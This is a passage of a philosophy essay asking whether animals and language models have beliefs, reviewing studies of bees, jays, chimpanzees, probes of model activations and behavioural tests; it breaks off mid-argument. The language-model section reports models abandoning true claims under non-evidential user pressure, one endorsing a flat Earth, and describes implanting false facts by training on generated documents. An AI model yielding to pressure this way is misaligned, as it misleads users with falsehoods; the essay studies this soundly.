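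Flores reaches this requirement by asking what we need the word "belief" for. People want to know, among other things, whose minds they could change with evidence rather than by bullying or appealing to feelings. In a particular conversation, that depends on whether the other person is present, is willing to listen and will change their mind in the time available. But a word that many people use for many purposes can't depend on such details. Flores argues that once we leave them out, the capacity to respond to evidence remains.

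Someone might object that we mainly use "belief" to predict and explain what people do. Flores replies that we also use "desire" for that, so we still have to say what is special about belief. This is fair, but functionalists such as Stalnaker can answer that belief and desire play different roles in producing action. Flores's account of conversation also fits some believers better than others. Nobody tries to change a bee's mind by offering it reasons, yet Flores counts bees as believers. The account supports this only if we remove so much of the conversation that what remains has little connection with the original purpose.

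The requirement itself may be right even if this argument for it is not. Flores tests it on several cases:

- People with delusions often resist evidence, but many of them put effort into avoiding it, which would be pointless if it could not affect them. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which asks patients to examine the evidence for what they think, helps many of them give up a delusion. So their delusions can still be beliefs.
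- Bees update their maps when they get new information from a dance, so their states plausibly pass.
- Caterpillars climb trees to find food by moving towards the light. If someone puts a lamp at the bottom of the tree, they climb down and starve. The caterpillars can't use any other information to correct this, so whatever guides them is not a belief.
- A teacher who is marking essays at home can imagine being on a tropical beach. Her senses tell her plainly that she isn't, and her beliefs follow, but the daydream continues. So it isn't a belief.

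McCarthy's thermostat is more like the caterpillar than the bee. If someone holds a candle under it in a cold room, it turns off the heating, and nothing else it registers could stop it. Flores also excludes states that can change only through repeated experience of two things together, because evidence can change a belief in a single step. This makes the requirement stricter than it first appears, and leaves room for dispute about whether creatures that learn mainly by association meet it.

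For Flores, a state that *nothing* could change would not be a belief, even if it guided action, combined with other beliefs and led the person to make sincere assertions. Many people would still call it a belief. Flores admits that this intuition is appealing but resists it, because calling the state a belief would wrongly suggest that there was some point in reasoning with the person.

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even after someone measures them. For Crane, this is a reason to deny that perceptions are beliefs, because no evidence revises them. Byrne disagrees, suggesting that simpler animals always believe what they see, since they had no need to evolve a separate step of accepting it, and that people probably inherited the same arrangement. On his view, someone who has measured the lines believes both that they are equal and that they are unequal, but has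 learned to keep the second belief from guiding what they do. He compares this second belief to a delusion, which may also be cut off from a person's other beliefs.

But many delusions eventually respond to evidence, while the way the lines look does not. If Flores is right, the delusions are beliefs whose capacity to respond to evidence is masked, and the look of the lines is a state that has no such capacity. Byrne's point that beliefs can resist evidence allows for his view but gives little reason to accept it. His argument from evolution is better, though it doesn't rule out that people inherited a perceptual state that used to be a belief and no longer functions as one.

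None of this shows that believers must recognise reasons as reasons. On Flores's account, a creature can update its beliefs without reflection, language or even awareness that it is doing so. Flores therefore disagrees with Davidson and McDowell, who don't count animals as believers. Flores also rejects Grace Helton's argument that believers can revise their beliefs because they ought to, and nobody ought to do what they can't. We can say that a bee's state is out of date without saying that the bee ought to have updated it.

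Hurley suggests that recognising reasons can seem necessary because we connect having a reason both with a creature's own point of view and with the ability to draw general conclusions from conceptual premises. She thinks the first does not require the second. An animal may have a reason, from its own point of view, to avoid a rival without being able to state a principle about rivals or apply it to anything else.

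If being able to respond to evidence is enough, the argument from reasons supports much the same conclusion as the argument from inference. A bee can correct its map without justifying the correction to anyone, but it has to combine new information with old, so the information probably needs to have parts that the bee can rearrange.

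## Whether animals believe or only hold information

Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, then swerves and climbs a maple. The dog misses the swerve, rests its paws on the oak and barks up at the branches. Most people would say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. Malcolm agreed, but he denied that the dog can have the *thought* that the cat is there.

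The dog can't have the information that the cat is in the oak, in Dretske's sense, because the cat isn't there. If the dog only holds information, that information must be about something else, such as which way the cat was last running. It is unclear whether that could explain everything the dog does.

### Which tree does the dog have in mind?

Davidson retold the story to argue that the dog has no such belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) sets out his objection. The oak may also be the oldest tree in the garden and the one the cat climbed last time. Does the dog believe that the cat is in the oldest tree, or that it is in the same tree as before? A person could believe one without the other, and we could ask which. Davidson thought that nothing a dog does could show which it believes.

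He added that a belief gets its subject matter from other beliefs. To believe that something is a tree, one needs many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water. No particular belief is essential, but there must be a great many and most must be true. Without speech, Davidson thought, we have no grounds for crediting the dog with them. We then can't even say that its belief is about a cat, as opposed to the surface of a cat, so it doesn't help to say, with Armstrong, that we are only picking out what the belief is about. (Davidson's argument from surprise is separate.)

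Stich drew a more cautious conclusion from similar premises. Starzak and Newen explain in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* that he allowed that a creature could have far fewer beliefs than we do, but thought we can say what it believes only if it shares enough of our background beliefs. A dog might therefore have beliefs that we can never put into words.

Both arguments face the difficulty that no two people share all their background beliefs either. People who lived two thousand years ago lacked many of ours, yet we explain their actions by their beliefs. Starzak and Newen conclude that a report of a belief needs only to be close enough for its purpose. A three-year-old may have no idea what makes someone an uncle, but saying that she believes Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow still explains why she has started painting him a picture.

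Experiments can also narrow down how an animal thinks of things. Suppose the dog always goes to the tree the cat was running towards, whether or not it is the oldest tree or the one the cat climbed last time. We can then drop the other two descriptions from our account of how the dog thinks of the tree. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers would combine such tests with a stipulation. For example, "tree" in a report about a dog could mean only "tall thing that cats can climb". *Thoughts Animals Can Think* calls the demand for more precision the specificity argument, and answers it partly with Stalnaker's account of content.

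Some descriptions will remain undecided, but that makes the content of the dog's belief vague rather than showing that it has none. However, these replies show only that *if* the dog has beliefs, we can say roughly what they are. That doesn't establish that it has beliefs, because we can also say roughly what a thermometer indicates.

### Fixed responses and flexible ones

Starzak and Newen think we can find out whether an animal has beliefs before we know what it believes. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest because they detect the smell of oleic acid. Once we know an ant has registered the smell, we can roughly predict what it will do. But we can't predict whether someone will go to the beach just from knowing that they believe the sun is shining. As with Ramsey's map, that depends on what else they believe and what they want.

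Learning alone does not turn held information into belief. When a predator comes near its nest, a piping plover lures the predator away by pretending to have a broken wing. Plovers learn which people are harmless and stop performing for them. But the display is all that a plover does about a predator in that situation, so learning only changes what triggers it. Ruth Millikan calls states like the plover's *pushmi-pullyu representations* because they register how things are and direct a response at the same time.

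Starzak and Newen's test for belief is whether an animal can use a piece of information for various purposes, including new ones. They think this flexibility comes in degrees and can vary even within one animal. Vervet monkeys, for example, have a particular way of escaping from each of eagles, snakes and leopards, but they use what they know about one another in many ways. The test is stricter than Dretske's later account, in which a state can become a belief by coming to control a single movement.

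### Ants and bees finding their way

The desert ant *Cataglyphis* hunts for dead insects along a winding path that can take it more than 100 metres from its nest. It then runs home in a nearly straight line. It does this by *path integration*, keeping a running total of how far it has gone in each direction. An ant that has gone 30 metres east and 40 metres north is 50 metres from home. If someone moves the ant as it sets off for home, it runs the distance and direction that would have taken it to the nest from where it was picked up, and then starts to search.

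In 2006 Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf found that desert ants measure distance by something like counting steps. They let ants walk 10 metres to some food, then lengthened the legs of some by gluing on bristles and shortened the legs of others. On the way back, the ants with longer legs went about 15 metres before searching for the nest, and those with shortened legs went less than 6.

The ants on stilts were in a state that misrepresented how far they had gone. But a running total connected to a steering mechanism explains their behaviour, much as a bent strip of metal explains a thermostat's. So a mistake alone doesn't show that Malcolm's dog has a belief. Ants would provide better evidence of belief if they combined two such totals, for example by going straight from one feeding place to another along a route they had never taken.

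Honeybees come closer to this. Menzel and colleagues (2005) caught bees as they left the hive or a feeder, released them somewhere unexpected and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew the course they had been on when caught. After a slow search, they flew straight to the hive, or to the feeder and then the hive, often from places where they could see neither.

Menzel's group took this as evidence of a map-like memory. Critics of the group's later work, including Cheung and colleagues in 2014, replied that bees might instead recognise parts of the skyline and remember which way to fly from there. To rule this out, researchers would have to release bees where no familiar skyline could guide them, which is difficult because bees explore widely before they start foraging. Whichever explanation is right, the bees could head for either of two goals. They also use information about food both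 to fly to it and to direct other bees there by dancing. Starzak and Newen note that a bee may have to store the direction for many minutes and correct it as the sun moves.

Giurfa and colleagues (2001) tested whether bees could learn a more abstract rule. Some bees got a reward for choosing the corridor whose colour matched the one at the entrance, and others for choosing the corridor that didn't match. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the bees then followed the same rule with smells. They seem to have grasped sameness and difference.

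A simpler explanation is that a bee's brain responds less strongly to something it has just met. The bee could then learn to choose whichever corridor produces the weaker response, without representing anything as the same. Cope and colleagues showed in 2018 that a computer model of the bee brain could solve the task in roughly this way. Researchers could look for a representation of sameness by testing whether bees can tell a matching pair of patterns from a mismatched pair when they have met all the patterns equally recently, since a weaker response to recent patterns would not help them do this.

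### Jays, rats and what the animal wants

Scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. Clayton and Dickinson (1998) let jays hide peanuts and wax worms in trays of sand. Jays prefer worms, but these birds had learned that worms rot within a few days. They searched for worms first if they had hidden them four hours earlier, but for peanuts if they had hidden the worms five days earlier. The researchers had removed the food and replaced the sand, so the birds couldn't go by smell. Jays that had always found fresh worms searched for worms after either delay.

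The jays seem to remember what they hid, where, and how long ago. But perhaps each memory fades, and a jay learns to look for worms only while the memory is strong. The jays might also use the information only to find food again. Starzak and Newen therefore call states with this limited flexibility "belief-like".

A later experiment makes a fixed rule less plausible. In 2003, Clayton, Yu and Dickinson let jays hide crickets, then gave them new information about how fast crickets go off. The jays changed where they searched. They had combined an old memory with something they learned later, as we would expect of a belief by Stich's criterion of inferential integration.

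Rats can learn that if they find ordinary food in one arm of a maze in the morning, they will find chocolate in another at midday. Starzak and Newen think this justifies attributing a belief of that form to the rat, because it combines information about a kind of food, a place and a time, and can learn new combinations quickly. A sceptic could say that the rat has only acquired a complicated habit of running to one arm at midday after finding food in another that morning.

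We can test whether an action is a habit by changing what the animal wants. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then gave some of the rats the pellets away from the lever and made them ill afterwards. When these rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, they pressed it less than the others did. Pressing the lever had never made them ill, so their aversion to the pellets must have affected their pressing because they represented what the lever used to bring. Adams found that rats with much longer training kept pressing despite the aversion. A rat's lever pressing can therefore depend on something like a belief at first and later become a habit.

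This also suggests a test for Malcolm's dog. If it has only learned to bark at whatever tree a cat runs towards, losing interest in the cat should make little difference to its barking. If it believes that the cat is in the oak, its behaviour should depend on what it wants from the cat. It might wait quietly, or keep away from the oak if it had just been scratched by the cat.

### Chimpanzees that change their minds

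Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, studied how chimpanzees respond to conflicting evidence about where food is. In their first two experiments, a chimpanzee got a clue that favoured one box and made a choice. It then got a clue that favoured another box and could choose again. The procedure, which Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) reproduces, used these clues:

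| Experiment | Weaker clue | Stronger clue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rattle when the experimenter shook the box | A view into the box through glass |
| 2 | Traces of food behind the box | A rattle when the experimenter shook the box |

On some other trials the chimpanzees chose only once and got what was in that box, so they could never tell whether their first choice would count. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that 15 animals took part and that in both experiments they were significantly more likely to switch if the weaker clue had come first. A rattle was the weaker clue in one experiment and the stronger in the other, so they weren't just following a rule to trust or ignore rattles.

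This doesn't yet require belief. Each clue might just make the animal more likely to reach for a certain box, with a sight adding more than a rattle and a rattle more than traces. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes a third experiment that also fits this explanation. After the researchers took away the box with the strong clue, the chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak clue over an empty one. In a fourth experiment, a new kind of clue changed their choices more than a repeat of an old one, such as a second shake of the same box. The simple explanation accounts for this only if we also assume that a repeated sound has less effect.

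The fifth experiment is harder to explain in this way. A chimpanzee heard a rattle and chose the box it came from. The experimenter then revealed either a stone or a leaf. In a visual version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a picture of an apple glued to a screen or a clear screen. The 22 chimpanzees were significantly more likely to switch boxes after the stone or the picture, and the effect was much the same for sounds and sights. Neither a stone nor a leaf is food, and neither is direct evidence about the other box. The important difference seems to be that a stone, unlike a leaf, could have made the noise.

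Separate tendencies to reach for boxes would not easily explain this, because the chimpanzee has to connect the stone with a sound it heard earlier and stop expecting food because of that connection.

Schleihauf and colleagues go further and conclude that the chimpanzees reflectively weigh evidence *as* evidence. Jan Engelmann, one of them, imagines a chimpanzee thinking that the stone "defeats my evidence". But the simpler thought that the thing that rattled was a stone would be enough. That thought is about the box, not the chimpanzee's reasons, just as "There's no coin here after all" is about a pocket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics have made the same point about other experiments on whether animals think about their own thoughts. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Christopher Krupenye, who was not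 involved in the study, agrees that the chimpanzees reflect but is agnostic about the content of their reflection, which may be mainly pictures.

The case for belief doesn't depend on reflection, since Flores's requirement is only that a believer be able to respond to evidence. Other studies add to that case:

- Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose between two cups and then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. They accepted it more often when they hadn't seen where the food went. By Ramsey's way of measuring belief, they were less confident.
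- *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* reports that apes looked for more information when old and new evidence conflicted and were equally strong. They checked first where they had originally expected the food to be, which suggests that the new evidence had not simply replaced the old.
- In a further experiment in the conference abstract, 22 chimpanzees saw a competitor choose the opposite box. They changed their choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did. This result is weaker statistically (p = 0.043).

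### Dogs, pigs and two-year-olds

One could test whether an animal thinks about its evidence by making a source unreliable and seeing whether the animal distrusts the next thing it learns from that source. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, tried this with 39 dogs, 21 pigs and 36 two-year-old children. One person always indicated the screen that hid a reward, by crouching, lifting something or making a sound. Another did the same things but was right only half the time. Each person switched to a new action twice. A subject who had worked out that the second person was unreliable should have been wary of that person's new action from the start.

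None of the three groups followed the reliable person more than the unreliable one. They became less willing to follow either person in later trials, which may show that they noticed something was wrong but didn't work out which person was unreliable. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* found that adults can tell a reliable person from an unreliable one.

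Two-year-olds also fail this test, and they surely have beliefs, so failing it can't show that dogs and pigs have none. These failures do count against assuming that anything able to revise a belief can also assess where the belief came from.

### Which explanation is simpler?

Psychologists often prefer to explain behaviour without belief because they think such explanations are simpler. They appeal to Morgan's Canon, the rule that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. C. Lloyd Morgan illustrated it with Tony, a fox terrier who lifted the latch of a garden gate with his head and got out into the road. Tony might have understood how the latch worked, or he might only have learned to associate it with getting out.

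Simplicity, however, has several senses, and they conflict. An explanation may be simple because it credits the animal with less sophisticated abilities, explains many kinds of behaviour by one ability, or requires fewer evolutionary changes. A running total explains the ant's behaviour more simply than a belief does, in every sense that matters here. To explain the chimpanzees' behaviour without appeal to belief, we could suppose that clues add up, that repeated sounds count for less, and that stones cancel rattles while leaves don't. Each assumption is modest, but together they are less simple than supposing that the chimpanzees have a view about where the food is and change it when they learn more.

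Chimpanzees are also closely related to us, so if we use beliefs to solve such problems, they may well do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Elliott Sober's warning that common descent makes this more likely, though it may still be unlikely. The argument gives less support to the claim that bees have beliefs, because our last common ancestor with them lived more than 500 million years ago.

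### Simple concepts, maps and thinking without words

Peter Carruthers credits bees with beliefs and simple concepts. A bee that has found nectar can use the information to go back or to dance, and if someone moves the bee, it can set off for home. Its behavior depends on its goal as well as its information. It can also represent nectar as being in different directions, and different things as being in the same direction. Carruthers thinks this is enough for concepts, because a thinker need only be able to combine each concept with some others, not all.

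He holds that beliefs are fully separate from motives, and that some species are more flexible than others because of differences in working memory. Starzak and Newen think it more likely that evolution separated beliefs from motives gradually. The jays and the vervet monkeys fit their view well, since both seem to use some information more freely than other information.

The evidence that bees combine information is also weaker than people once thought. James Gould reported that bees ignored dances directing them to the middle of a lake, as if they had checked the dance against a map and found it implausible. Wray and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2008 and found that bees set out for the lake as readily as for a place on land.

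Elisabeth Camp takes a position between Carruthers and those who deny that animals have concepts. She thinks some animals have conceptual thought, because they can recombine their representations and use them when the things represented are absent. But she doubts that they think in anything like sentences. Baboons, for example, keep track of who outranks whom, both within families and between them. A family tree could represent these rankings, with higher-ranking families and individuals further to one side. Any baboon could occupy any place in the tree, so its parts can recombine. But the tree represents only kinship and rank. Like a map, it also can't show that one of two baboons is dominant without showing which one.

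On this view, whether an animal has concepts depends partly on what it is thinking about. Like Hurley's monkey, a baboon might be able to think about its companions in ways that it can't think about fruit.

José Luis Bermúdez once argued, with Macpherson, that only creatures with a language have concepts, and he explained what animals do by nonconceptual states. In *Thinking Without Words* (2003), he instead allows that creatures without language can have beliefs and reason about what to do. He works out what an animal believes by asking what would have to be true for its action to get it what it wants. Barking up the oak will help the dog catch the cat only if the cat is in the oak, so the dog believes the cat is there. This resembles Stalnaker's definition, so Bermúdez also needs an answer to Byrne's example of the woman who has no idea that Stalnaker once owned her fridge.

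Bermúdez holds that animals can think without words, but can't think about thoughts, and can't reason logically because their thoughts lack the structure of sentences. He has suggested that they can still do something similar to logical reasoning by using pairs of opposites, such as "present" and "absent", and links between one state of affairs and another. This could explain an apparent counterexample from Jones and Call, whose chimpanzees adjusted their choice when they learned what was in the cup they had *not* chosen, as if reasoning that the food was in one cup or the other, and not in this one. The chimpanzees could have learned that when food is absent from one cup it is present in the other, without having the concepts of *or* and *not*.

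The chimpanzees that gave up on the rattling box are a counterexample to the first claim if they were thinking about their evidence, but not if they thought only that a stone had made the noise.

### Does every animal that perceives also believe?

Byrne goes further than any of these philosophers, arguing that all perception involves belief, even in lizards and bees. Perception helps animals find food, shelter and mates, and plausibly it does this by giving them knowledge of their surroundings, and so beliefs. They may not know that they are perceiving anything, but Byrne thinks they don't need to, because an animal can see that a dark spot is moving without being aware that it sees this.

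If simpler animals always believe what they see, as Byrne suggests, then belief is as old as perception, and so are concepts, given his thin notion of a concept. Single-celled organisms such as paramecia, however, only register what stimulates their surface and don't perceive their surroundings.

The argument depends on the claim that perception helps animals by giving them *knowledge*. A plover that sees a fox benefits from being in a state that depends on the fox and produces the right display. Calling this state knowledge adds nothing to the explanation unless the plover can use it for something else. Byrne could reply that belief isn't a disposition to behave in many ways, so a belief may have only one use. But then he needs another reason to say that the plover believes a predator is near, rather than merely holding that information. The fact that we naturally say the plover knows is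 weak evidence, because we also naturally say that an automatic door knows when to open. Some philosophers, including Eric Marcus, would add that "believes" has a different meaning when we apply it to animals.

Byrne's appeal to evolution can also support the opposite view. If evolution works in small steps, the first animals to perceive may have had only pushmi-pullyu representations, which later separated into beliefs and desires. Perception would then be older than belief, and some living animals might still perceive without believing.

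Even on Byrne's view, not every state that guides an animal is a belief. The desert ant sees landmarks, so he would say it believes something about them. But its record of its steps comes from its own legs, not from perceiving its surroundings. If that record is more like what a paramecium registers, the ant that runs past its nest on stilts need not believe that the nest is further on.

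## Whether language models believe or only hold information

Chimpanzees can't tell researchers what they think, so researchers have to infer it from their behavior. A language model can answer almost any question in fluent English, but this is weak evidence of belief, because developers train it to produce fluent text. When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", it might believe that Paris is the capital, or it might only hold information about which words tend to follow others. A model is easier to study than a chimpanzee in one respect, because researchers can record every number it computes, change any of them and run it again.

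### How a model predicts text

To train a language model, developers give it the beginning of a passage, such as an encyclopaedia article, and have it assign a probability to each possible next *token*, usually a word or part of a word. They then adjust the model's internal settings, called *weights*, to slightly raise the probability it gives to the actual next token, and repeat this over an enormous amount of text. Later, people or other models rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely.

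The trained model converts each word of its input into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. At each layer, the list for a word takes in information from the words before it, so the list for "bank" differs between "river bank" and "savings bank". These numbers are the model's *activations*, and the last list determines its prediction. The weights normally stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the activations depend on the input. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare this to the difference between standing and occurrent beliefs.

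Some critics conclude that a model doesn't know anything because it only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured people for leaving descendants rather than for having true beliefs, yet people still form true beliefs about many things. Representing France correctly may likewise help a model predict sentences about France.

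### What a probe shows

A *probe* is a small, separate program that classifies a model's activations. To build one for truth, researchers feed the model many statements that they have labelled true or false, record its activations, and look for a pattern that separates the two groups. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* gives the formulas for a simple version:

*w* = (average activations for true statements) − (average activations for false statements)

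probability that a new statement is true = σ(*w* · *a*)

*a* is the list of activations for the new statement, and σ converts any number into a number between 0 and 1. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but suppose a model had only two, which averaged (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones. Then *w* is (2, 0). A new statement with activations (0.8, 3) scores 2 × 0.8 + 0 × 3 = 1.6, which σ converts to about 0.83, so the probe classifies it as true. The second activation makes no difference because its average was the same for both groups.

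The probe receives only the model's activations, so if it classifies new statements correctly, the activations must carry the information it needs. Later layers receive the same activations, so the information is available to them too. In that sense the model holds the information, but it may not use it. A tree's rings likewise carry information about its age that the tree doesn't use.

Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the problem with Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model may have been keeping track of the board, but because the moves determine the position, a probe that had learned the rules could have worked out the position from a record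 of the moves in the activations, even if the model never did.

To find out, the researchers edited the activations. When they changed what the model's state indicated about a square, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. That is good evidence that the model used the information, although later work suggests that it chose moves partly by a collection of narrow rules.

Probe results also depend on which labels researchers choose. Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probes for "black" and "white" squares give very different results from probes for squares that belong to "me" and "you". A successful probe may therefore support only a nonconceptual attribution, which uses the researchers' terms rather than the model's.

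Using information is also not obviously enough for belief, since the controller of the water tank does that too.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a state in a language model is belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions, which they call accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. We can apply each to the sentence "Paris is the capital of France".

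*Accuracy* requires that the state mark this sentence as true, and get most other sentences right where the model's training should have equipped it to do so. Herrmann and Levinstein require this even though beliefs can be false, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models succeed, and because an interpreter needs a starting assumption. Someone learning an unknown language would first assume that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, and find out about their mistakes later.

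Accuracy alone is too weak a requirement. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that did well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negations. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. The probes had detected something other than truth that accompanied it in affirmative sentences, perhaps that certain words belong together.

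*Coherence* requires that if a state marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true, it also marks the negation as false and "France has Paris as its capital" as true. How it marks combinations, such as "Paris is the capital of France and Proust was French", should also be consistent with how it marks their parts. Researchers can test this even where they don't know the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer would not accept both that it is even and that it is odd. However, what is true in some imaginary world is also coherent, and what most Westerners believe is fairly coherent, so a coherent state might represent either of these instead of what the model itself takes to be true.

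*Uniformity* requires that the same pattern mark both the sentence about Paris and "Seven is larger than two" as true. Otherwise, we could not use a probe that works for cities to find out what a model believes about numbers. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that the pattern could differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include this condition partly because it is useful to researchers. That makes it doubtful as a requirement for belief, since we attribute beliefs to people without asking whether their brains store facts about cities and numbers in the same way.

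*Use* requires that the state help determine what the model outputs, as a belief would. Marks and Tegmark edited a model's activations so that, when asked whether a statement was true, it treated false statements as true and true ones as false. A belief should affect more than these answers. If an edit marks "Paris is the capital of France" as false, the model should also give worse advice to a tourist who wants to see the French parliament. Even then, it is hard to say in advance what the effect should be, because the same belief can lead to opposite actions depending on the model's goal, as with Ramsey's map. A model trying to mislead the tourist would also do better with true beliefs, but would give different advice.

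In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions with simple probes on the models' main stream of activations and on single *attention heads*, the components that move information from one word to another. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and pushing their activations in the direction a probe had found reliably changed their behavior. Probes trained on varied data found a pattern that was consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that they fit some standard accounts of belief, such as a minimal functionalism.

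Moderate coherence doesn't rule out belief, because people are not fully coherent either. A person who affirms a sentence and its negation on different days probably still understands "not". But when a state found by a probe responds wrongly to negation, it may not represent truth at all.

### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede argue that even a state that met all four conditions might not be a belief. A barrister may *accept* that her client is innocent, and plan the defence accordingly, without believing it. What she accepts guides her reasoning, has to be reasonably consistent, and can concern any subject, so researchers who found such a state with a probe could easily mistake it for a belief. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while what people accept depends on what is at stake. We can therefore tell the two apart by looking at her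 behaviour in other situations, such as whether she would trust the client alone in her home.

Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers who look inside models should tie what they find to behaviour in a wide range of settings. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide evidence of this kind. They tested nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas:

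- whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease, given real survey data;
- whether a certain player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, given the transcript so far;
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result.

For each case they asked 16 separate questions. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. Most of the decisions came in sets that described the same choice in different ways:

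| Bet: win if it is so, lose 1 point if not | Cost of missing a case, compared with a false alarm | Instruction: act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 times | 33.3% |
| 4 points | 4 times | 20% |
| 9 points | 9 times | 10% |
| 19 points | 19 times | 5% |

For example, a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1 is worth taking if the probability of winning, *p*, is above 20%, because 4*p* is then greater than 1 − *p*.

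Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single hidden number *z*, the model's degree of belief about the case, could explain all 16 answers. They assumed a simple relation between this number and each decision:

log odds of acting = α + β × (log odds of *z*), where β is positive.

If α is 1.39 and β is 2, the model has a 50% chance of acting when *z* is one third and an 80% chance when *z* is one half. For each new case, the researchers estimated *z* from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. In the best models, the answer to one plain question about the probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

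Weaker models also responded to the wording, often needing a higher probability before acting when the choice was described as a bet. The strongest models hardly showed this effect, and the points at which they began to act came closest to the thresholds in the table. This bears on the difference between belief and acceptance, because if higher stakes had also changed what the models treated as likely, their decisions would have drifted away from those thresholds. The stakes seem instead to have changed how the models acted on a steady estimate, as they would for a believer.

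Smolin and Wilder could fit their formula to two areas and still predict the best models' decisions in the third. A spreadsheet that worked out each patient's risk and compared it with the threshold would also pass this test perfectly, but it would be useless at Werewolf. Bennett appeals to similar variety when he treats a dog differently from a thermostat. A more serious limitation is that every decision was a single answer to a question, with no consequences for the model. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models believe anything. The results matter most on views like Dennett's, which make prediction the test of belief.

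### Giving way under pressure

A believer who gets no new evidence should not change its mind just because someone keeps pressing it. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for commitments that a model would keep even when it could not answer an argument against them. Most people, for example, would still believe that 2 + 2 = 4 after losing an argument about it with a clever sceptic.

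Researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. Each conversation began with one of five falsehoods: that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, the Moon landing was fake, evolution is false, the Earth is flat, or 2 + 2 = 5. The models rejected it. Over 20 turns, the user then appealed to friendship, questioned whether a model can know anything, exploited earlier concessions and criticised the model's way of arguing. None of this was evidence for the falsehood. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement about whether it was true.

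All 16 models gave way at least once. The older ones usually gave way within three to eight turns, and one of them, GPT-4o, went on to describe a sun that circles above the flat Earth like a lamp. Some of the newer models resisted appeals to friendship but gave way after conceding that their confidence only reflected patterns in their training data.

Sokol and colleagues set a severe test. They ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure at a turn if the model gave way there in any run. This produced 100 answers for each model and falsehood. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%. The answers in a conversation are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but one failure in 100 answers would be little evidence about the other 99. Sokol and colleagues also did not test people in the same conversations,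 and they note that a model might be going along with the user rather than changing its position. People also do this to end an argument.

The results do show that some models changed their answers for reasons unrelated to whether the answers were true. On Flores's account, the underlying states can still be beliefs if the models can also respond to evidence. Sokol and colleagues draw conclusions only about core beliefs, and people easily give up many ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that a friend still lives in Germany.

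Conversations also leave a model's weights unchanged, so they may reveal little about what it holds more permanently. Researchers can test this by training falsehoods into the model. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* describes one method, in which a language model writes many documents, including newspaper articles, recipes and research papers, as if from a world where the falsehood is true. Developers then use those documents to continue training the model they want to change.

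Suppose the falsehood is that Iceland has ten million inhabitants. When someone asks how much bread Icelanders eat in total, a model that has only learned to repeat the falsehood will give the usual figures, but if a model believes it, its figures should be higher. It should also stand by the population figure when someone challenges it or asks it to check its answer, and its activations for the claim should resemble those for facts it learned in the ordinary way.

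Falsehoods put in the model's instructions, or added by directly editing a few of its weights, usually fail such tests. Falsehoods taught by training on the documents often pass, but those that contradict basic knowledge of the world remain fragile and produce activations that differ from those for genuine knowledge. The successes look like what Stich called inferential integration, because the new information affects answers several steps away. The failures suggest that what a model has learned about the world is coherent enough to resist some changes, which is some evidence for the kind of stability that Sokol and colleagues did not find in conversation.

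### Is the information about the world or about words?

Everything so far supposes that a model's states are about such things as Paris and Iceland. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny this. They argue as follows:

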